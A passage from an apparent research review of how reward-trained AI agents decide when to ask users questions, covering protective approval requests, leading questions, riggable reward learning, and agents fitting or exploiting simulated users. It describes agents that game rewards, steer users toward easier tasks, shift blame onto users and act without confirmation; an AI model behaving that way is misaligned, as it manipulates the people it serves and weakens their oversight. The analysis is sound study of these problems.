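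This question would also score well on most other measures, because it addresses a real gap, the answer changes what the agent does and the task succeeds. But the user may have spent an hour on the answer, while the reward subtracts the same 0.1 as it would for a question that only required naming a dataset. The penalty has to include the work of answering, as it does in the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. Even then, a designer must decide whether the agent could have found the answer itself. An agent without access to the user's computer can reasonably ask the user to run the tests and report the result, but an agent with access should run them itself.

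Composer's case shows that training can teach an agent to avoid graded work by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues don't report that Composer's users ended up doing the work, so the claim that these questions shift work to users is an inference from the incentive.

### Approval as protection

An agent can also ask the user to approve what it was going to do anyway. If the result is bad, it then looks like the user's choice. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame shifts this way onto people who operate automated systems. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputations of the system and its designers.

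One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important cooling tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged that morning. The early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed human error. A reward function can shift blame in much the same way, though Elish isn't writing about agents trained by reward.

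Suppose a kept edit still earns 1 and a rejected edit still loses 1, but a rejected edit scores 0 if the user approved it beforehand. If the user approves 97% of requests whatever their quality, asking first has an expected reward of 0.97*p*, compared with 2*p* − 1 for acting without asking. Asking is better whenever *p* is below about 97%. For the crash, asking raises the expected reward from −0.2 to 0.39. The agent also becomes more reckless, because proposing an edit with a 5% chance of success now has a positive expected reward.

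Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. During each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

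With refusal rates like these, a user's approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, about 0.9% of the approved commands are still dangerous.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded them.

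Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Perhaps a plan gives them more to judge, or more of the plans are wrong. Frequent prompting also leads people to turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

None of this is evidence that training taught a model to seek approval to protect itself. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings require approval for every file write and shell command, so the prompts come from the product's rules, not the model's choice. The figures show how easily an agent could get approval if its reward made approval worth having. The claim that a model would learn to exploit this is inferred only from the incentive.

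### Questions chosen for their answers

A question can also steer the user towards an easier task for the agent. Suppose a user wants a slow sales report to load faster. The agent can show figures stored the night before, which works 95% of the time, or rewrite the calculation, which keeps the figures current but works only 60% of the time. If the agent describes both options, 40% of users choose the stored figures. If it asks only "Shall I store the figures so that the report loads instantly?", 80% agree, and half of them would have chosen the rewrite if the agent had described both options.

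If the reward is 1 for completing whatever the user agreed to, the neutral question earns 0.74 on average and the leading question earns 0.88. But if we count only the successes that match what the user would have chosen after seeing both options, the leading question's average falls to 0.50.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

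Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. Let *R* be the reward function the agent ends up with and π its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. The process is *unriggable* if, from every point in the interaction,

E[*R* | π] is the same for every policy π

so that nothing the agent does can shift the goal it expects to end up with.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that playing white earns a reward for black's victory and vice versa. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about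 the world determine the right goal and the agent's questions only reveal it. For example, if both parents would always give the same answer, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

They then trained simple agents on a 4-by-3 grid. An agent could walk to the mother, the father, a pile of money (the banker's goal) or a stethoscope (the doctor's), and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked either parent treated both goals as equally likely. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

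When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the trained agent walked to the mother before collecting the money. She gave the same answer every time, so the agent learned nothing by asking. It asked only to have her answer on record, because the banker's goal counted in full only once she had stated it. The detour for this perfunctory question reduced the reward from 9.9 to 9.5.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asked neither. If it had asked, it would have been left with the goal worth 1, but without an answer it could take the money, worth 10, and count half of that value. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. In a third setting, the parents' answers were independent and each was equally likely to be either career. The agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2, but its true reward was only 2.45 because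 the father was often wrong.

Training therefore led agents to choose questions for the answers they would get, but these agents had 36 possible states and a learning rule that the researchers had designed to show the problem. The idea that a language model would ask the leading question about the sales report is still inferred from the incentive.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what a person would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In their grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted no matter which parent the agent asked. A designer can similarly write down the user's intention before the task begins and score the result against it. CLARITI's evaluation effectively did this, because the software tests that decided whether a fix worked existed before CLARITI asked anything. Live training is harder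 to protect. Cursor's users decide whether to keep an edit after talking to the agent, so a leading question could affect their decision. Many users also don't have a settled intention until someone asks them.

### When the decision belongs to the user

One counterargument is that agents should often ask for approval, even when they are nearly sure of the answer. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the user wants it to delete an old database, and a wrong deletion would do 1,000 times as much harm as an interruption. Asking could then prevent expected harm equal to that of 10 interruptions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

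But the benefit depends on whether the user reads the request. If users catch only 13.6% of wrong deletions, asking is barely worthwhile, because it prevents a loss equal to 1.36 interruptions. At 5%, it prevents a loss equal to only half an interruption, so asking does more harm than good. An agent that asks for approval of every harmless command can make its important requests worthless, because users may stop reading them.

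The user is also entitled to make some decisions regardless of what the agent predicts, such as whether to spend their money or publish under their name. A company may also require a manager to approve any change to its payment system. The value-of-a-question formula can miss these reasons to ask because it includes only how much the answer improves the result.

To tell a proper approval request from a protective one, we can imagine that the agent would be penalized equally for a bad result whether or not the user had approved the action. The request is proper if there is still a good reason to ask, because the user might refuse or has the right to decide. The request to delete the database passes this test if the user is paying attention. "Shall I go ahead with the rollback?" fails if the engineer has already ordered the rollback and the agent has learned nothing new since, but it would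 pass if the agent had just discovered that the rollback would log out every customer.

Evaluators could check the same thing from the user's side by occasionally replacing a sound proposal with a bad one, as in the study with paid testers. If users approve both equally often, their approval shouldn't excuse the agent.

Using this test directly as a reward would unfairly penalize the agent when a user knowingly accepts a 30% risk that an update will fail and the update then fails. The agent would learn to resist reasonable risks that users want to take. A designer could instead score how accurately the agent describes the risk. About 30% of the updates it describes as having a 30% chance of failure should fail.

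## How simulated users differ from people

Few researchers can train or test an agent in live use, as Cursor does, so most rely on simulated users. This affects how useful a question appears, because a simulated user usually knows the answer, understands the question and doesn't mind being asked again. Researchers have run the same tasks with people and with simulated users to see how much they differ.

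### How a simulated user is built

The usual simulated user is a language model whose prompt contains the whole task. Tau-bench, a widely used benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, works this way. In one task, reproduced in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is also full-size and backlit, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. The language model plays the customer. The agent can't see the prompt, so it has to get the necessary details from the customer. It also has to look up and change records in a database and follow the company's policies. At the end, a program gives a reward of 1 if the database is in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything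 the task requires, and 0 otherwise.

The alternative to simulating the user with a language model is a fixed program, like the one in HiL-Bench, that stores an answer for each piece of information missing from the task and releases it when the agent's question matches. Such a program is consistent, and it can withhold the answer when a question is vague, whereas a language model that produces overly detailed replies may reveal it.

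A real user may not know the answer to an agent's question, or may misread it, answer only the first of three questions, get irritated or close the window. A simulated user that runs on a fixed program does none of this unless its designer adds it. One that runs on a language model could imitate all of it, but is unlikely to when its prompt contains the answers and an instruction to pursue the task.

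Some designers try to build these limits into simulated users. The simulated user in *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark of 306 tasks, has defined limits on its knowledge. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues) proposes a simulator with four kinds of uncooperative behaviour. Google Research's *ConvApparel* tests whether simulated users react plausibly to a frustrating agent.

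### People in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 165 tau-bench tasks with 451 people in place of the simulated user. They recruited them in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant read a customer's instructions and chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Four of these were fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, and the rest were general-purpose.

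They compared people and models on four dimensions of behaviour:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, meaning how much the user discloses and how early
- clarification, meaning how often the user expresses doubt or certainty, asks something or pushes back
- error reaction, meaning signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach

Each dimension combines several measures. If a behaviour has the value *M* for the model and *H* for people, the similarity score is

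similarity = 100 · 2 · min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48.

The User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four cover the dimensions above. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

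The index is only a rough guide to whether a simulator is suitable for testing how agents ask questions. Almost two thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from communication style and ratings. Ratings matter for over-asking, but the style score counts things like "please" and dashes, which have little to do with whether an answer is useful. None of the index's four dimensions directly measures whether the user answers the agent's questions correctly. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates a simulator by how well assistants trained with it perform with real people.

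A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

### Early information, false doubt and patience

The individual behaviours are more informative than the index. Simulated users tend to give information before the agent asks for it. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned models, gave 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per message, compared with 2.6 for people. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing this customer typed a name and a postcode, then a user ID after a login error, and replied "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, asked unprompted for the refund through PayPal, and finished in three turns.

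*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from outside customer service. It compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones, covering trip planning, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. In every scenario except gifts, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people more often worked step by step. The comparison is looser than on tau-bench, because the people had more varied tasks and talked to a wider range of assistants.

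Simulated users express doubt differently from people. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the rate for people, even when its instructions were clear. In one conversation, it played a customer exchanging a set of luggage who wondered whether they were "cursed with bad luck" and then gave the agent another email address to try. The doubt was only in the tone, and the agent still got the information it needed, unlike the agent whose customer didn't know which order to return. UserLM-8B, by contrast, hedged in only 3.0% of its messages and expressed certainty in 10.6%, while people expressed certainty in 1.0% of theirs.

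When the agent made mistakes, people were more accusatory than any of the simulators, which tended to try something else. The GPT-4o simulator changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. In an airline task where the agent couldn't find the right booking, the person twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the booking and suggested that the agent add three bags to a different one in the meantime. But Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours across all messages without checking that each instance followed an error, so the figures don't measure how a simulator reacts to a particular mistake.

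The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated users who cooperate and volunteer information. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary cooperation by itself. The agent did worse with the four fine-tuned models than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

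A simulated user can produce realistic success rates without behaving realistically. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated users, its error in matching the agent's success rates was 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but its User-Sim Index was only 60.3. A developer who checks only whether agents succeed about as often with a simulator as with people could therefore miss most of the differences in how the simulator talks.

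To make the simulator behave more like a person, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini on 50 of the tasks to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | Prompt to act more human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
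| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Error in matching success rates | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made GPT-5-mini less polite and slower to give information, but it also made the model express too much uncertainty, and the simulator matched people less well overall. The test used only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work.

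### Rating the burden of questions

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had asked too few clarifying questions, too many or about the right number, and rated the effort of answering as low, medium or high. Language models rated the same conversations with the same survey. Models are poorly suited to answer these two items because they lose no time by replying and can only infer the burden from the text.

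Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose overall agreement with people was close to average for the models. It rated the experience of the interaction more leniently than people did, scoring the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale and the wish to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter on task success, by 0.15. The discussion of GPT-5.1 gives no figures for the two question ratings, so this general leniency is only indirect evidence that simulated users underrate the burden of questions.

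Tau-bench's own reward can't replace people's feedback. People's answers to all eight multiple-choice items, including the two about the agent's questions, had almost the same distribution whether the reward was 0 or 1. An agent could therefore annoy its users with questions without losing any of this reward.

A lenient simulated rater can hide over-asking. Suppose a company scores agents by their success rate minus 0.2 times the share of conversations in which the user complains of too many questions. Agent A succeeds 64% of the time and 10% of people complain, so it scores 0.62. Agent B asks far more, succeeds 68% of the time and draws complaints from 50% of people, so it scores 0.58. If a simulated rater complains in only 5% of A's conversations and 15% of B's, the scores become 0.63 and 0.65, and the company picks the agent that people like less. The ranking changes because the complaint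 rate falls by 35 percentage points for B, which asks more, but only 5 for A; an equal drop for both would have left the ranking unchanged.

### Changing only the simulated user

The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 tau-bench retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking, and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs. The two Claude figures differ by nearly nine points, but both had standard deviations of more than three points, so the true difference could be noticeably smaller. Sonnet 4.5's training data may also have included tau-bench.

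People then played the customer in 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer, from never to all five times. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far below the 50% with the simulated customer, but larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in that average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Across the six levels, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

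Some of this gap is probably an artifact of how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. If an agent has a 25% chance of success on a task, it will fail five times in a row about 24% of the time. Such a task would land in the "never" group and then look easier with people, even if people and simulated customers were identical, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. The difficulty levels were indeed unstable. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to another level.

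The gap also differed between groups of people. It was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, so no single simulated customer could match both.

The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty, and judged who caused each failure. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9% respectively. They link the higher share of user errors among people to ambiguity, misunderstandings and people following only part of the instructions. An agent could catch many of these problems by asking a well-chosen question, but a benchmark with simulated customers contains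 fewer of them.

### How close the participants were to real users

In both studies, paid participants acted out a customer's wishes from written instructions. A participant could misunderstand the instructions or be vague, but somebody had already decided what the customer wanted. Real users often haven't decided what they want, and they can give up when an agent wastes their time, while a paid participant has a reason to finish.

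Zhou and colleagues also removed some of the most awkward conversations. They kept only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role with reasonable effort and hadn't invented facts. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Some filtering was necessary to remove careless participants, but real users can be careless too, so the difference between simulated and real users is probably larger than the study measured.

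Later audits also found problems with tau-bench's tasks and rewards. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, though they may sometimes have been wrong because they couldn't see the database. Zhou and colleagues point out that people and simulators faced the same tasks, so these faults should affect the comparison less than the absolute rates. The comparison may still be affected if the scoring program rejects some valid solutions, since it could penalize people more often than simulators for departing from the expected path.

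The agents in the two studies, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, are no longer current, and newer ones may ask more or better questions. Zhou and colleagues tried five of their simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators ranked much the same, but they didn't repeat the conversations between people and the agent. Both studies cover only customer service in English. An engineer answering questions about their own software may know more than a customer, or have less patience.

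### Effects on a clarification score

A score can be wrong about questions before anyone trains an agent on it. In the rollback example, asking which release the engineer meant was worth 0.75 after subtracting the cost of the interruption, and guessing was worth 0.60. That assumed the engineer always gave the right answer. Suppose instead that the engineer answers correctly 60% of the time, misreads the question and names the wrong release 10% of the time, and says "whatever you think" 30% of the time. The expected success after asking is then

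0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.66

Subtracting 0.05 for the interruption leaves 0.61, so asking is barely better than guessing. An evaluation with a simulated engineer who always answers correctly would still score asking at 0.75.

The error grows as the agent asks more questions, because a simulated user will probably answer the tenth as carefully as the first. The scores may then never show when further questions start to do harm, and an agent that asks about everything can look thorough.

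Simulated users can also make good questions look useless. If a simulated customer gives the order number, the reason for the return and the refund method in the first message, an agent that would have asked for them scores the same as one that would have guessed. Checking for misunderstandings loses its value too. When the engineer names the wrong release, the agent could reply, "That one is live and customers are using it. Is it the one you mean?" A simulated engineer who never misreads anything would always answer yes, so the question would count as perfunctory.

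Because the errors can raise or lower the score, a designer can't correct it by taking a fixed amount off for every question. Scores from different user models aren't comparable, because a difference of nine points between two agents could come entirely from their simulated users. Testing every agent with the same set of user models would show whether an agent's lead depends on one of them, but it wouldn't reveal a habit that all the user models share, such as answering every question.

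## What agents learn from training with simulated users

An unrealistic simulated user distorts an agent's score in an evaluation, but in training it also changes the agent's behaviour. The simulator's replies help determine whether a task succeeds, so training reinforces any wording that gets a hint or a favourable reply from the simulator, whether or not it would work on a person.

Suppose an agent doing a rollback needs to know which release the engineer means and when customers can be interrupted. The simulated engineer's prompt contains both facts. Asking about the release gets only the first, but "Please tell me everything I should know" makes the simulator recite its whole prompt. In four training attempts, two make the general request and succeed. The other two ask only about the release and guess the time, and one guesses wrong. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the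 average is 0.75, so GRPO reinforces the general request both times. It reinforces the specific question in the attempt that succeeded, but discourages it three times as strongly in the one that failed. Although the agent is rewarded only for real successes, it learns to ask a generic question, to which a busy engineer would reply "just roll it back".

Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's *transition function*, the rule that determines what follows each of the agent's actions. A language model playing the user is much more predictable than a person, which makes this rule nearly deterministic. Wording that works once then works almost every time, so it is easy to learn.

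### One simulator at two temperatures

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested whether training with a more predictable simulated user leads to a worse agent. LOGIGEN generates tasks in which an agent must change a database for a user while following a company's rules. As in tau-bench, the reward depends on the final database, so the agent isn't rewarded just for sounding helpful. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on part of these tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user both times. The two runs differed only in the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. One run used 0.1, where replies hardly vary, and the other used 1.0, where they vary much more.

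The agent trained at temperature 0.1 earned more reward and reached its plateau sooner than the agent trained at 1.0. The researchers then tested both agents at successive points in training on τ²-bench, an extended version of tau-bench. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, the 0.1 agent kept its high scores throughout. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the 0.1 agent's scores rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, though the training reward showed no such decline. The 1.0 agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook those of the 0.1 agent.

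This is the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues found in their artificial worlds. It came well after CLARITI's training stopped, at roughly 200 steps.

Zeng and colleagues infer from the curves alone that the agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. They show no conversation in which this happens. The decline appeared only with the unfamiliar customer, which is good evidence that the agent had adapted to the simulated user it trained with. But it could have adapted without exploiting that user. For example, it might have learned to expect details in a certain order and then mishandled customers who gave them in a different one. The higher training reward is also weak evidence of exploitation, because a consistent user is easier to learn from.

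The paper's headline result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench, also calls for caution. The main LOGIGEN model was trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature 1.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also plays the customer in that test, while many of the comparison models were tested with GPT-4.1 in that role.

An agent's fit to one simulator can also fade with more training. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent with a small simulator and another with a larger model from the same family. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight passes, this advantage was gone. The differences were within the noise, so the experiment doesn't contradict LOGIGEN's, but it doesn't suggest that longer training always makes the problem worse.

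### Whether people notice the improvement

Suh and colleagues tested trained assistants on people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat assistant with the same reward, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user with a given goal, such as having a text rewritten concisely. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to OpenAI's models. Two judge models, which could see the user's goal, scored each conversation.

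In the study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. For at least five turns, they picked the reply they preferred and continued from it. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing model.

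The training with the role-playing model had looked like a success. These are the judges' scores out of 100 when each assistant talked to different simulators:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing model with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
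| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 20 points higher than the untrained one when tested with that same simulator. It still scored 12 points higher with the two simulators fine-tuned on human messages, although people saw no improvement. The more realistic simulators therefore reduced the overestimate but did not eliminate it. The judges may also have contributed to it, since these scores apparently come from the same two models that supplied the training reward, and an assistant can learn to produce what those models rate highly.

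Suh and colleagues used other judges to compare the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Giving the role-playing model a persona raised its assistant's win rate to 61.3%. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised its assistant's win rate to 75.0%.

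These results show that an assistant can learn to please a simulated user without becoming more useful to people. The study didn't count clarifying questions, so it offers only indirect evidence about them. Writing tasks also have no single correct result, and the choice between the two simulators made no significant difference on WildBench's maths and coding tasks.

### Training with users who say less

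Training with less cooperative simulated users might help if cooperative ones are the problem. Bao and colleagues tested one version of this idea. They gave each sentence in the simulated user's replies a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced by a marker meaning "inaudible". The user's knowledge and goals stayed the same, and the simulator received no information about which sentences the agent had missed. The agents were Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, working on τ²-bench's retail tasks and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions.

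The larger model's success rates were as follows, with "masked" meaning 40% in both training and testing.

| Replies in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking made every agent less successful, and training with masked replies did not reverse the drop. Mixing masked and full replies, or increasing the masking gradually, also gave no improvement beyond the noise.

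The smaller model's results on ToolWOZ are less clear than Bao and colleagues suggest. In the main comparison, its success rate with masked replies was 62.1% after masked training and 63.7% after training with full replies. But a separate masked training run, which used the training and checkpoint-selection settings of a later experiment, reached 72.0%. The researchers didn't repeat the training with full replies under those settings, so it is unclear which kind of training works better for this model.

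One reason harsher training can fail is that GRPO gives every message in a conversation the same credit. If an agent asks for a missing date, but the masking removes the answer and the booking fails, GRPO discourages the good question along with everything else. A very harsh simulated user can also make every attempt at a task fail. If the success rate falls from 50% to 10%, the chance that all eight attempts fail rises from 0.4% to 43%. When the reward is only success or failure, the agent learns nothing from such a group.

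Asking more often did not reliably help the agents. On ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a masked reply. Success changed by +1.9 points for the untrained model and −1.2 points for the one trained with full replies, both within the noise. The researchers then copied 150 conversations at points where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each one in different ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the average reward by 11 points. A single request to repeat recovered 41% of that gain, while asking whenever anything was masked recovered 12%. An audit later found labelling errors in 45 of the 150 cases, and in the other 105 a single request recovered 25%.

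Rewarding the questions did not help either. Bao and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.1 for any attempt to repair a gap, such as asking for missing information. More than a third of the bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message, so the bonus often rewarded questions that repaired nothing. Over 40 training steps, the agent did not learn to earn the bonus in a larger share of task attempts, and its success on new tasks stayed the same. The bonus changed the relative rewards in only 6.6% of groups, which left little signal for training.

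Training with full replies made the model more likely to act without confirmation, which matters more for deference than the success rates do. When masking removed a customer's "yes", the untrained 4-billion-parameter model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18%. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. Bao and colleagues point out that the reward depends only on the final database, so it doesn't penalize acting without confirmation. If the simulated customer rarely refuses, going ahead is probably even less likely to lower the reward. An agent that goes ahead without a clear answer will sometimes make changes that real customers would have refused.

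Training with masked replies had a different drawback. When Bao and colleagues tested the agent trained this way with full replies, its τ²-bench conversations contained 28.7 sentences from the user, compared with 19.1 for the agent trained with full replies, although the user took no more turns. Longer replies protect against losing any one sentence, but the reward doesn't count the user's effort in writing them.

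Bao and colleagues got better results by changing how they assigned credit. In their method, STAGPO, the agent writes a hidden note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares actions from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation. In their worked example, the agent reaches a restaurant booking without knowing the day in three of eight attempts. In two of them it asks for the day and succeeds, and in the third it books without asking and fails. If half of the eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives the two questions a credit of 1 each and the premature booking −1. STAGPO raises the credit for the questions to about 1.5 on average and lowers the credit for the booking to −2.09.

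When tested with masked replies, the larger model succeeded in 74.6% of ToolWOZ tasks after training with GRPO, 80.8% after STAGPO with full replies, and 81.5% after STAGPO with masked replies. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from STAGPO's better credit assignment, and very little from training with the harsher user. These are single runs, so the 0.7-point difference between the two STAGPO results could be chance.

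The experiment also covers only one kind of difficult user. The agent sees a marker when something is missing, and the simulated user can supply it if asked. Real users leave things out without any sign that something is missing, and some don't know the answer.

### Simulators trained to resemble people

Researchers can also try to make the simulator more like a person, rather than harsher. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and on users' reports of why they had written each message. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as leaving criteria unstated, changing the requirements step by step and not cooperating with requests for clarification.

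The researchers froze the MIMESIS simulator, trained agents with it, and compared them with agents trained the same way with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. They tested both groups in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulators that neither group had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with all nine, scoring 29.5 on average against 26.1. This consistency makes it unlikely that they had merely learned MIMESIS's quirks. But all nine simulators are language models, and an average score across environments doesn't measure whether the agents asked better questions.

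Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of tau-bench conversations with real users and in more than 82% when leading models simulated the users. Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6% for an agent based on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took their real-user figure from that study, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier simulated users.

An agent can also exploit a learned simulator. Suh and colleagues warn that theirs has learned only from the kinds of conversation in its training data. As an agent changes during training, it may steer conversations outside that range, where the simulator's replies become unrealistic and exploitable. They suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few further turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But a clarifying question often helps only several turns later, so an agent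 trained this way may never learn to ask one.

Training a simulator also requires a score for how human it seems, and the simulator can game that score in turn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a judge model compare a real person's message with a simulated one. The judge gave a score *s* from 1, if the real message seemed more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated message did. The reward was

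(min(*s*, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

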